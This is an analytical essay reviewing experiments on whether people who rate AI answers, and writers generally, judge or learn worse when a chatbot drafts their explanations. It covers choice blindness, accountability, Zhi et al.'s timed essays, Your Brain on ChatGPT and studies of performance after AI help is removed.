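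These experiments suggest that raters and expert reviewers, who judge text by other people or models all day, can learn a good deal without writing the text themselves. But the experiments don't show that they can let a model write the review, because reviewing normally includes writing comments and the experiments don't separate finding a fault from explaining it. A rater who finds the faults and has a chatbot explain them loses little if the benefit comes from finding faults, but most of it if it comes from explaining them.

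A fairly inexpensive experiment could test this. Everyone would review the same texts, and then some would write their own comments, some would edit a model's comments and some would write nothing. The experiment would also need to measure how well participants find faults in a new text. Both earlier experiments measured how well students wrote afterwards, which is a rather different skill.

### Which tasks a writer can hand over

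In *Writing Is Not Thinking* (2026), Fourie uses ideas from economics to ask when scholars should let a model write for them. He splits writing into seven tasks. The table gives his view of each, alongside a roughly equivalent task for someone rating two answers.

| Task | Fourie's view | Equivalent for a rater |
|---|---|---|
| Putting settled content into grammatical sentences | Often possible to delegate | Turning "second answer, wrong date" into prose |
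| Making a vague idea explicit enough to inspect | Builds understanding when someone is learning or discovering | Working out why an answer seems wrong |
| Producing alternative claims, structures and phrasings | Useful only with criteria for comparing them | Listing possible faults |
| Revising and criticising | People and AI may complement each other | Checking a draft critique against the answers |
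| Selecting and verifying | The author remains accountable | Deciding which faults are real |
| Choosing emphasis, order and examples | Part of judgment, because it changes what readers believe | Deciding which fault matters most |
| Practising all of this | Today's text alone cannot show its value | Becoming a better rater |

Fourie would readily hand over only the first task. The case for this is strongest for people who work in a second language. In his example, a researcher needs three hours to write a page of publishable English that takes a native speaker one. A model can save her most of that extra time without changing her evidence. It can also help a rater who sees exactly what is wrong with an answer but struggles to explain it in English, so a blanket ban on AI help is hard on such people.

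Fourie also expects faster drafting to let authors test more versions of an argument. If a version takes seven hours to write and one to check, an author with 40 hours can test five versions. If a model cuts the writing to one hour, the author can test 20. Raters have much less to gain because they presumably spend most of their time reading. If checking two answers takes ten minutes and writing the rationale takes two minutes, instant drafting would save only a sixth of their time.

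He advises writing one's own account first and getting help with the language afterwards. He predicts that an uncertain author who reads a model's draft first will drift towards its framing and stop looking for alternatives too soon, though he acknowledges that this is untested for scholars.

The economist Deirdre McCloskey objected to this kind of division in 1985. According to Fourie, she argued that nobody can separate content from expression, because writers discover the details of an argument only by writing it out, and often find in the process that its foundations are flawed. If she is right, a writer can't delegate the wording without also delegating the thinking.

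Fourie accepts that writing forms content, which is why he worries about delegating the first attempt to put a problem into words. But his calculation about the effort of drafting assumes that making a draft easier to produce leaves the work of judging it unchanged, and he concedes that he has no full answer to McCloskey on this. He replies that composing and judging are easiest to separate in routine text, such as a description of a settled method, and hardest to separate in an original argument from uncertain evidence, where he thinks delegation is most dangerous anyway.

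The keystroke experiment gives Fourie some support. Students who had already outlined what they were going to say gained little from composing the sentences, so wording may well be separable from thinking once the content is settled. But it can be hard to know when it is settled. A rater can be quite sure that the second answer is worse, and notice only when writing down the reason that it applies equally to the first. Raters would catch some of these mistakes if they wrote one rough sentence before opening the chatbot, which could still fix the grammar.

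## Jam tastings and switched photographs: when giving reasons misleads

The case against AI drafting assumes that people who state their reasons judge better than people who don't. But some well-known psychology experiments suggest that people's stated reasons can have little to do with how they chose, or can make the choice worse. If this is true of raters, a chatbot that writes their explanations for them may do little harm.

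### Explaining a taste

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 college students rate several brands of strawberry jam and compared their ratings with those of experts. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed with the experts less than students who did not. Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*, a blog post that relies on a popular book by Jonah Lehrer, reports a correlation with the experts of 0.55 for students who only tasted and rated. That is quite good for amateurs, so there was room for analysis to make the ratings less accurate.

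In another experiment, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

Wilson and Schooler think that people who look for reasons settle on whatever is easy to notice and base their preference on it. JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making* describes what they settle on as salient but ultimately irrelevant. A student might find it much easier to say that a jam is lumpy than to say why it tastes good, and mark it down for the lumps. Evaluating every attribute can also impair judgment by making the options look more alike. Grading creative writing with a long rubric could have the same effect.

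These results are not very strong evidence about rating work. The jam experiment was small and seems to have no published direct replication. Agreement with experts is also an odd standard for taste, since a student who dislikes the experts' favourite jam hasn't made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that people's attitudes might be better informed after they think about reasons. Their argument that thinking about reasons can do harm assumes that people often form satisfactory preferences without doing so. This is plausible for jam but much less so for a proof or a computer program.

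### Defending the wrong photograph

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, had people explain choices they had never made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the rounds, after the participant pointed to a face, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. The participant then explained why they had chosen that face.

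Participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when switches they identified afterwards were included. Switches between dissimilar faces were no easier to notice. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a switch.

Participants' explanations for the switched photographs were about as long, detailed and confident as the ones they gave for their real choices. Some mentioned features that only the switched face had, such as dark hair when the participant had picked a blonde woman. Others fitted the original choice instead. For example, one participant holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled.

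So people can sincerely defend a choice they didn't make. They may still have had a good reason for their original choice, and invented a new one only when they looked at the new face. Johansson and colleagues also had no doubt that most participants would have caught the switches if asked to look for them.

Hall (2010) found much the same with jam and tea. Participants had just eaten or smelled the samples, but they noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when cinnamon-apple jam was swapped for bitter grapefruit.

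People are somewhat better at noticing switches in opinions they care about. In a 2012 experiment by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, a survey secretly reversed some of people's stated moral opinions. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people noticed between a third and a half of the reversals at the time, but also defended reversed positions on contested issues. In a 2013 experiment, reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. Defending a view can apparently lead people to adopt it, so giving a rationale for the wrong answer could change what a person believes as well as what gets recorded.

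Wu then tried the switch on people rating AI answers. Fifty crowd workers each compared 20 pairs of answers. Four times, Wu asked the worker to explain their choice but showed the rejected answer as the one they had picked. Workers objected to only 9% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One worker had picked an answer linking the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the worker praised its "specific and accurate information".

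The explanations are more reassuring than the 91% of swaps that passed without objection:

| What the worker wrote after a swap | Share of 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was the wrong answer | 9.0% |
| Reasons that matched the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that matched the swapped answer | 21.0% |
| Praise too vague to match either | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the explanations clearly defended the wrong answer. Nine workers who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so some had noticed something without saying so at the time. The page hid the other answer, whereas professional rating platforms often show both. The workers' choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, barely better than chance, so many workers probably had no strong preference to forget.

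The swap also did not change which answer the worker had originally picked. The experiment is therefore a reason to distrust explanations, but it is much weaker evidence about the quality of the original ratings.

### Asking raters for evidence

Asking for reasons seems to work much better when people can point to evidence. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues had crowd workers judge whether web pages were relevant to a search, such as one by someone who wanted to adopt a dog. In one version of the task, workers gave only a rating, and in another they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page that supported it.

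Individual workers matched an established set of expert judgments 65% of the time without the quotation and 80% of the time with it. They also agreed with each other more. Experienced workers took only slightly longer with the quotation, 29 seconds per page instead of 27. When McDonnell and colleagues combined five workers' ratings, accuracy rose less, from 86% to 92%.

The researchers suggest that finding a quotation makes people think more carefully, and that faking one takes about as much effort as doing the job honestly. The second explanation may account for much of the gain. About 54% of the pages were relevant, so a worker who called every page relevant would have scored 54%. Workers who only gave ratings scored 65%, so many of them were probably hardly reading. The researchers did not screen out unreliable workers, and some careless ones may have avoided the version with more to do.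 A conscientious specialist would presumably gain less from having to find a quotation.

*Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, by Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, reaches the same conclusion but appears to draw on largely the same set of about 10,000 judgments, so it adds little independent support.

The workers also only had to find evidence, not write anything. That is a good argument for making raters point to the false date or the failing line of code, but a weak one for making them write a paragraph about it. Raters would keep most of this benefit if a chatbot turned their chosen quotation into a sentence, but they would lose it if the chatbot chose the quotation.

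Quotations also helped other people check the ratings. In another version, a second worker saw the first worker's rating and quotation and could change the rating. Accuracy with one reviewer was 85%, about the same as with five workers who had given only ratings. One worker had marked a page "definitely not relevant" to adopting a dog, but quoted a passage about dogs that needed new homes. The reviewer realised that the rating must have been a slip.

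### Expecting to answer for a judgment

Raters may think harder if they expect someone to question them. Psychologists call this accountability. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of it do not improve judgment. It helps when people know before they decide that they will have to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they don't feel pressed to justify what they have already said or done.

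In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers cite a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock to argue that accountability doesn't always improve judgment. In some experiments it made people pay more attention to evidence against their view and give better-calibrated probabilities. In others it made them more defensive, more willing to keep putting money into failing projects, and more easily distracted by uninformative details.

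*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested when each response occurs. The researchers asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty. Some expected their answers to stay confidential, while others expected to justify them to another participant whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Participants wrote their thoughts either before or after marking their position.

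The researchers scored the thoughts from 1 to 7 for how well they recognised and connected different sides of an issue. Among people who wrote before taking a position, those who expected to face a stranger whose views they didn't know averaged 2.05, compared with 1.56 for those who expected confidentiality. Among people who took a position first, the same expectation lowered the average from 1.64 to 1.39, and they mostly collected reasons why they were right.

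People who knew their audience's politics and wrote down their thoughts first shifted their attitudes towards the audience's. On a 7-point scale where higher scores were more liberal, attitudes averaged 5.49 before a liberal audience and 4.37 before a conservative one. *Do the Right Thing* describes a similar problem in a simulated meeting of advertising staff, where accountability could lead people to favour information acceptable to those they answered to over the most accurate information. Raters who know what their employer likes to read face the same temptation.

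The 1989 scores measure complexity, and a balanced paragraph can still reach the wrong conclusion. Everyone in the accountable groups also knew about the coming discussion before they took a position, so people who took a position first might have thought about it carefully and then written down only the reasons that supported it. A rationale written after a grade could be just as one-sided even if the grader judged the work carefully.

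It is harder to show that accountability makes people check machines properly. Skitka, in *Automation*, had 80 undergraduates do simulated flight tasks, half of them with an automated aid. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. The gauges contradicted the aid six times, and students with the aid followed it in an average of 3.92 of those cases. Overall, they still responded correctly to more events than students without the aid, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84.

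In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make professional pilots accountable for their performance in simulated flights, and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. An email telling raters that someone might review their work could easily have no effect either.

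The reason people follow the machine may also matter. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish between following a system without checking it and following it despite knowing of evidence against it. Having to cite a gauge reading should help people who never looked at the gauges, but people who looked and trusted the machine anyway could write down an excuse.

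### Facts, tastes and timing

Much of the disagreement between these experiments probably comes from their testing different kinds of judgment. People can point to a sentence on a web page to show that the page is relevant, but they can't do the same to show that a jam tastes good, so they may give whatever reason is easy to put into words. Rating AI answers requires both kinds of judgment. A rater can point to a false date, but may struggle to explain why one short story is more engaging than another and end up rewarding the one with more adjectives.

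Timing matters too, but giving reasons early does not guarantee a better judgment. The jam tasters analysed their reasons before rating the jams and still did worse. Expecting to face a critic differs from listing reasons because it motivates people to look for the weak points in their own view.

Raters might do better to find evidence before they grade factual accuracy or code, but to grade style before they explain the grade. The explanation of a style grade might then become a one-sided defence, but it couldn't distort the grade. This is a guess, because none of these experiments varied the order of these steps for people rating AI outputs.

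Companies should also check whether some of the grades are correct. Tetlock and Mellers warn that people judged only on their process can end up putting their effort into looking rigorous. In the forecasting experiment in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), people accountable for both process and results were more accurate than people accountable for process alone. For raters, results could mean scores on planted items with known answers.

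### What a fluent defence is worth

A fluent defence shows that someone understands an answer well enough to argue for it, but it is poor evidence that the stated reasons led to the choice, and even poorer evidence that the choice was right. A reason is more informative if a second person can check it and it would be false of the rejected answer. A second person can't check "clear and helpful", and it could also describe the rejected answer. Oral examiners of AI researchers would have to allow for the same problem, even if follow-up questions make reasons harder to improvise. A clumsy defence is also weak evidence that a choice was wrong, because the students who gave no reasons for their jam ratings agreed more closely with the experts than those who did.

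This evidence weakens the case against AI drafting, at least for matters of taste and for explanations written after the decision. If the rater would only have been defending a choice already made, a chatbot's paragraph may be no worse a guide to how they chose. Reading it might still lead them to the wrong choice, but that is a separate problem.

But people's own reasons can expose their mistakes. The worker who rejected the dog adoption page revealed the error by quoting a passage that contradicted the rating. A chatbot asked to justify the same rating would probably have found a passage that fitted it, and the reviewer would have been much less likely to notice the error.

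## Essays written with a model at the start, at the end or not at all

If people's own reasons can expose their mistakes, it matters whether they work those reasons out before or after a chatbot offers some. A rater can ask for a draft before reading the two answers properly, or form a view first and then ask what they missed. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested both orders on 393 crowd workers.

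### A decision about polluted water

Participants played a city council member. A company, Hallman, had contaminated the local water and was offering a $19 million settlement if the city dropped its lawsuits and gave up future claims. Participants had to decide whether to accept and explain their reasoning in an essay, using seven documents. A campaign group opposed the deal in a pamphlet, while a chemical workers' union supported it. A government brochure described the chemical's health risks but stated that the risks at low levels were unknown. One document, an interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday, was irrelevant.

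This task resembles an overseer's work more than most school essays do, because participants had to weigh unfamiliar sources of uneven quality and justify a choice.

Some participants never had a chatbot. Others had one for the first third of their time, for the final third or throughout. About half the participants had 10 minutes and the rest had 30, which made eight groups of 39 to 52 people. In a pilot with no time limit, people had taken about 20 minutes. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed, and had all seven documents loaded.

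Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on whether a source was trustworthy. They lost a point for each fabrication, writing error or repeated argument. A language model scored the essays, and a researcher who scored 100 of them by hand agreed with it about 95% of the time on whether a given argument was present. After writing their essays, participants summarised as many of the documents as they could remember, for up to seven points.

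| When people had the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Recall, 10 minutes | Recall, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays when given 10 minutes and the worst when given 30. The extra time raised scores by about three points for people who never had the chatbot and almost four for people who got it at the end, but by just 0.7 points for people who had it only at the start and 1.2 for people who had it throughout.

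The standard errors in the paper imply that essay scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. On that basis, compared with no access, early access to the chatbot raised scores by about 0.36 of a standard deviation when people had 10 minutes and lowered them by 0.43 when they had 30. Constant access raised scores by 0.25 with 10 minutes and lowered them by 0.36 with 30. With 30 minutes, access reduced recall by more than it reduced essay scores, by roughly 0.5 of a standard deviation for early users and 0.6 for people with constant access.

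The reversal is fairly solid. If the timing of access had the same effect under both time limits, chance would produce a pattern this strong less than once in a thousand experiments. The evidence for differences between individual groups is much weaker. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did clearly better than those who got it late, but not significantly better than those who never had it. With 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly in essay scores, and the only clearly significant gap in recall was between people who had the chatbot throughout and people who never had it.

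Early access may still be harmful, because an experiment with about 50 people in each group would miss a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations roughly half the time. Pooling the groups makes a difference easier to detect. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start averaged 4.6 and those who began alone averaged 5.8, a gap of nearly three standard errors. This is reasonable evidence of harm, although it is weaker if someone chose the comparison after seeing the scores.

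### Why the extra time went to waste

With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout saw an average of 6.7 valid arguments in its replies, but their essays contained only 4.4. Essays by people with no chatbot averaged 5.1.

Between 4% and 15% of participants with access to the chatbot, depending on the group, copied any of its text. Many used it to summarise the documents or check facts. But among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout opened an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for those who worked without it. With the chatbot throughout, people given 30 minutes also came up with hardly any more arguments of their own than people given only 10.

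Zhi and colleagues think the chatbot's first replies anchored participants, so that they stopped looking for other documents and arguments. If so, just asking for a summary of two answers before reading them could make a rater overlook something. But participants had to stay until the time ran out and got the same fee however well they wrote, so some may simply have felt after a few minutes with the chatbot that they had done enough. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

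Participants also judged whether eight factual statements about the documents were right or wrong, and the timing of chatbot access made no significant difference. Scores were only 50% to 59%, so the test may have been too hard to detect much of a difference. But when participants rated how trustworthy each source was, those who had the chatbot throughout a 30-minute task got 34% right, compared with 44% for those who never had it. This matters for oversight, which depends heavily on noticing when a confident claim has a poor source.

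The essay score has its own weakness, because it mostly counts arguments. An essay with six points for and against the settlement scores higher than one with three, even if the shorter essay contains the decisive point. A good critique of an AI's answer often needs only the right point. The lower scores therefore show that people developed the case less fully, but don't necessarily show that they judged it worse.

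The 10-minute results may also be more relevant to ordinary rating work, because raters with long queues are similarly short of time. The chatbot seems to have improved the essays of people who had too little time without reducing how much they remembered, since nobody in that position remembered much. Telling such raters to think for themselves first, without giving them more time, could easily produce worse rationales.

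### Second thoughts near the end

In a study by Zhi and colleagues, people who worked alone for 30 minutes wrote very one-sided essays. The average difference between the number of arguments on each side was 4.41 among people who never had a chatbot and 3.42 among those who got one for the last 10 minutes, although both groups made about the same number of arguments in total. If every argument counted for one side or the other, the first group averaged about 4.8 arguments on one side and 0.4 on the other, and the second group averaged about 4.3 and 0.9.

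One participant wrote an essay against the settlement, then asked the chatbot whether the city should accept it. The chatbot listed pros and cons, and the participant added a sentence saying the deal would bring immediate financial relief and end the litigation. Eight people who had argued only against the settlement added an average of about two arguments in its favour.

The text really did improve, but the improvement may be mostly limited to the text. The participant with the extra sentence could have weighed the new points carefully or added them because a list was on the screen. Balance also isn't always better, because if one of two AI answers contains a dangerous error, the best rationale will be rather one-sided.

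People who had the chatbot from the start also had lower one-sidedness scores than people who worked alone. However, they made fewer arguments, which limits how far the number of arguments on one side can exceed the number on the other.

Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking after the task barely varied with access to the chatbot. Zhi and colleagues conclude that self-reports can miss effects that a test of performance picks up. That is probably right, but on the questionnaire they adapted, people report, for example, whether they check how sound the reasons behind an argument are. That sounds more like a question about general habits than about the last half hour, so the answers shouldn't change much. Either way, a company that asks its raters whether a drafting tool has affected their judgment is unlikely to learn much from the answers.

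### Quoting your own essay

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more famous experiment, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In it, 54 people wrote essays in three sessions while a headset recorded their brain activity. One group could use only ChatGPT, another could use websites but no AI, and the third had no tools. Everyone had 20 minutes per essay, on topics such as whether having too many choices is a problem. Interviewers then asked participants to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. The table shows how many quoted one correctly.

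| Session | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Second | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Third | 12 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The striking result is from the first session, when nobody knew they would be asked to quote their essay. Kosmyna told Time that people who wrote with ChatGPT "basically didn't integrate any of it" into their memory. This fits the first session but not the later ones, in which most of them could quote a sentence. The gap of four people in the third session could easily be chance. ChatGPT users apparently could remember their essays when they had a reason to, or could at least memorise one sentence in case they were asked.

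The interviews about ownership are also less clear-cut than their reputation suggests. In the first session, 16 of the 18 people without tools said the essay was fully their own, compared with nine of the 18 ChatGPT users, three of whom said it wasn't theirs at all. But only six of the search-engine users claimed full ownership, fewer than in the ChatGPT group. By the third session, 12 ChatGPT users, 17 search-engine users and 18 people without tools claimed it.

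Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, point out that people may have been accurately reporting how much of the text they wrote. Someone who says they wrote half of an essay, when ChatGPT wrote the other half, has an accurate sense of what happened.

Stanković and colleagues also doubt that reciting a sentence is good evidence of learning. Long, complicated sentences are harder to memorise, and ChatGPT may write more of them. Understanding the argument matters more. Kosmyna and colleagues asked participants to summarise their main points but, as Stanković and colleagues note, did not report the results. This is unfortunate, because that question bears most directly on whether people could defend what they had handed in. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, proposes a similar test for scholars who use AI: they should be able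 to reconstruct the reasoning behind a claim and defend it, even if they could not have produced it from scratch. A rater who could do this for a rationale would pass even without remembering its wording.

The other criticisms are mostly statistical. Stanković and colleagues calculate that the design needed about 159 participants, roughly three times as many as it had. Some comparisons between essay topics use two to four essays per group. The researchers ran up to 1,000 tests on the brain recordings alone, and it is unclear how they corrected for running so many. Even with sound statistics, the recordings would be hard to interpret. Kosmyna herself says in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that more brain connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, because it can be a sign of deep engagement, inefficient thinking or overload.

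Kosmyna and colleagues do not appear to have published a point-by-point reply, but they had already conceded some of this. On the *Your Brain on ChatGPT* website, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) call the conclusions preliminary and acknowledge that the participants were few and came from neighbouring universities. In the website's summary, they call only for research into "any potential changes", whereas the paper warned of a "likely decrease in learning skills". In their *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, they ask journalists not to use words such as "dumb" or "harm".

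### An hour is not long enough

Three 20-minute essays amount to one hour of writing with ChatGPT over up to four months. It would be very surprising if that weakened a skill people had been building since primary school.

The claim about lasting effects comes mainly from an optional fourth session, which only 18 of the 54 people attended. In that session, people who had used ChatGPT swapped conditions with people who had written without tools. Kosmyna and colleagues report that the former ChatGPT users showed weaker brain connectivity and reused vocabulary from their earlier sessions. Yet teachers and an AI judge both gave their unaided essays high marks, which would be surprising if they had lost writing skill. Everyone chose from topics they had already written about, so the former ChatGPT users may have reused vocabulary simply because they remembered what they had written before.

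The session's results on quoting don't help because, according to Stanković and colleagues, the paper reports them in opposite directions in two places. No group repeated a topic with the same tool, so nobody can separate the effect of switching tools from the effect of writing about a topic twice. The researchers also had no unaided essays from the ChatGPT users at the beginning, so they can't know whether those people got worse.

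Zhi and colleagues had a much larger sample, but their experiment took place in one sitting, and all the tests were about the seven documents. People who open fewer documents will remember less about them. The experiment didn't test how well the same people would handle seven new documents a month later without a chatbot.

For oversight, though, the effect on a single text can matter even if the rater loses no skill. If an early chatbot draft leads the rater to miss the flaw that decides between two answers, the grade is wrong, even if the rater would have caught the flaw without the draft.

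### Writing first and asking later

Fourie's advice to write one's own account before getting help now has some experimental support. In Zhi's experiment, some people with 30 minutes had the chatbot for the first 10 and others had it for the last 10, so both groups worked alone for 20 minutes. Those who began alone scored 5.77, against 4.51 for those who began with the chatbot. The difference isn't statistically significant by itself, but it is in the same direction as the results of two experiments that Zhi and colleagues cite. Kumar and colleagues found that a model's explanations of maths problems helped students most if they had first tried the problems themselves. Qin and colleagues found that writers who had a model throughout a creative task produced ideas that were less original than those of writers who got it halfway through.

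In *Think first, ChatGPT later*, Wong and Qiu (2026) tested how people performed on the next task. They asked 196 university students to improve a product. Some worked alone, some used ChatGPT however they liked, and a third group had to come up with their own ideas before working with ChatGPT to improve, develop and evaluate them. All the students then invented a product without ChatGPT.

On the first task, students who used ChatGPT freely were the most creative. On the second, they were about as creative as students who had worked alone all along, and students who had thought first did better than both groups. Students who used ChatGPT freely most often told it to produce the solution. Those who had thought first more often used it to improve their own ideas, and this accounted for part of their later advantage in originality.

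This result is encouraging for the practice of writing one's own account first, but it has limits. Students who used ChatGPT freely missed the gain but did no worse than those who never used it. The group that thought first also had instructions on what to do with ChatGPT afterwards, which may have mattered as much as the order. Students who worked alone also did all their own thinking, but they did not get the same benefit. Similarly, in the experiment by Su and colleagues, people who wrote entirely by themselves were not the best critics. Perhaps the useful part is comparing one's own attempt with someone else's. Inventing products is also very different from finding faults in an AI's answer, where a new idea has no value if it is false.

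Some people write first without being told to. Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, gave eight students unlimited use of a chatbot for a short essay, and six of them started writing before they asked it anything. Another eight could send it only three prompts and got short replies that encouraged them to develop their own ideas. Five of these eight said they would submit the essay as independent work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited use. Essay quality was about the same in these two groups and in a third group of eight students who had no chatbot, but with so few students, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

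Teachers have similar rules. One English teacher told Education Week (2025) that students who want AI as a writing partner must come to it "having written first". Steve Graham, who led the newer of the two writing-to-learn meta-analyses, warned in the same article that students who bring their own ideas still lose practice in constructing sentences if ChatGPT writes the essay. That loss is serious for a fifteen-year-old but matters much less for a rater, who has to judge correctly which answer is better and why.

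For raters, the main obstacle is time. In Zhi's experiment, the people who had 10 minutes and got the chatbot only at the end wrote the worst essays, and 38% of them made little or no use of it. But a rater's own account can be far shorter than an essay. A rater who has read both answers could write one rough line in well under a minute, naming the better answer, the main fault in the other and the sentence that contains it.

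The rater's next question to the chatbot probably matters too. In the 30-minute group that got the chatbot late, people most often used it to seek reassurance about arguments they had already made. Asking it for the best case for the rejected answer seems more likely to reveal a mistake. Saving the rough line would also let a company compare it with the final rationale and see whether the chatbot had only fixed the grammar or had changed the reason.

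## What people can do after the AI is taken away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* describes three experiments that Grace Liu and colleagues ran with 1,222 crowd workers. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty, some with a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5, that already had the solution to each problem. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The second experiment repeated this with a pretest. The third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and people did worse after losing the AI helper. Each session lasted about 15 minutes.

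In each pair of figures below, the first is for people who had just lost access to the chatbot and the second is for people who never had one.

| Experiment | People analysed | Test problems solved | Gap in standard deviations | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 185 and 120 | 57% and 74% | 0.45 | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions with a pretest | 308 and 277 | 71% and 77% | 0.20 | 10% and 7% |
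| Reading | 85 and 83 | 76% and 89% | 0.42 | 8% and 1% |

The first result is probably inflated. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without a chatbot and only 6 of the 191 with one. The second experiment screened people with the pretest instead, and the gap shrank to six percentage points.

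People also skipped problems more often after losing the chatbot, although the difference was not significant in the second experiment. Skipping did not reduce their pay. Even if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment. The rest came from wrong answers, which bored people also give. Fourie cites four experiments with 3,562 participants in which people were more bored and less motivated when they returned to working alone after using a model, but another experiment he cites found no loss of motivation. If boredom explains most of the drop, a break or a bonus might undo it.

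In the second experiment, 61% of the people with a chatbot said they had mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65% of the test problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who never had a chatbot. The 37 people who said they had not used their chatbot solved 89%, 12 points more than people who never had one. Having a chatbot without using it can't have improved their fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though pretest scores did not differ significantly. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been less motivated, so their lower scores don't show that asking for answers does harm.

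Scoring lower than the comparison group also doesn't mean that people got worse, because the comparison group had more practice. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) had 124 people solve logic puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes with or without the option of buying hints, then alone again. Each hint gave the position of one of the six objects that people had to put in order. Between the two solo rounds, the number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without hints, 1.66 in the group with expensive hints and 1.32 in the group with cheap ones. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the no-hint and cheap-hint groups about one time in ten. Cheap hints may have slowed learning, but every group improved on average.

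### Practising cover letters with an AI

In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found that AI help can improve how well people later perform without it. In one experiment, 2,238 people rewrote a poor cover letter and took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making a text easy to navigate. Some then practised on another letter with an AI tool that rewrote text to follow those principles. Others practised alone or not at all. Finally, everyone rewrote a new letter without AI.

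People who had practised with the AI tool wrote better letters than people who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations straight afterwards and 0.41 a day later, even though they had spent slightly less time practising and typed about a quarter as much. People who had practised alone did no better the next day than people who had not practised at all, which counts against the view that composing a text is what builds skill.

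In another experiment, with 2,003 people, some participants could look at a letter that the AI had rewritten but not edit it. They improved as much as people who practised with the tool, and in a smaller follow-up group the benefit was still there a day later. The tool did slightly better than personal feedback from professional editors, by 0.20 standard deviations.

However, the scoring favoured people who had used the tool. Lira and colleagues had a language model grade the letters on the same five principles that the lesson taught and the tool applied, so the tool showed people what would earn marks. Human graders using those principles largely agreed with the model. But when other people chose which of two letters was more likely to earn an interview, they picked letters from the AI group 54% of the time and letters from people who had practised alone 50% of the time. They did not prefer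 the AI group's letters to those of people who had worked with an editor.

### Answers and examples

A cover letter rewritten by a chatbot shows what a principle such as "less is more" looks like in practice, and people can use the same shorter sentences and clearer layout in their next letter. A chatbot's answer to a fraction problem gives them little they can use on the next one. Lira and colleagues doubt that their result would extend to mathematics or programming, where a finished answer often doesn't reveal how someone reached it.

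The feedback people got when they worked alone also differed between experiments. In the fraction experiments, they saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. People who practised writing cover letters alone got one suggested improvement and never saw a good version of the letter. Fourie cites older research in which true beginners often learned more from worked examples than from unguided attempts, while people with some preparation may benefit from struggling first.

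The timing of the tests can't explain the conflict, because Lira and colleagues found a benefit both immediately and a day later.

A classroom experiment by Bastani and colleagues, described by Fourie, is better evidence about answers and hints because the researchers assigned students to one or the other. Almost 1,000 secondary-school students practised mathematics. During practice, those with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and those with a version that gave hints but withheld answers did 127% better. Once the AI was taken away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% below those who had never had AI. Students who had used the version that withheld answers largely avoided this loss.

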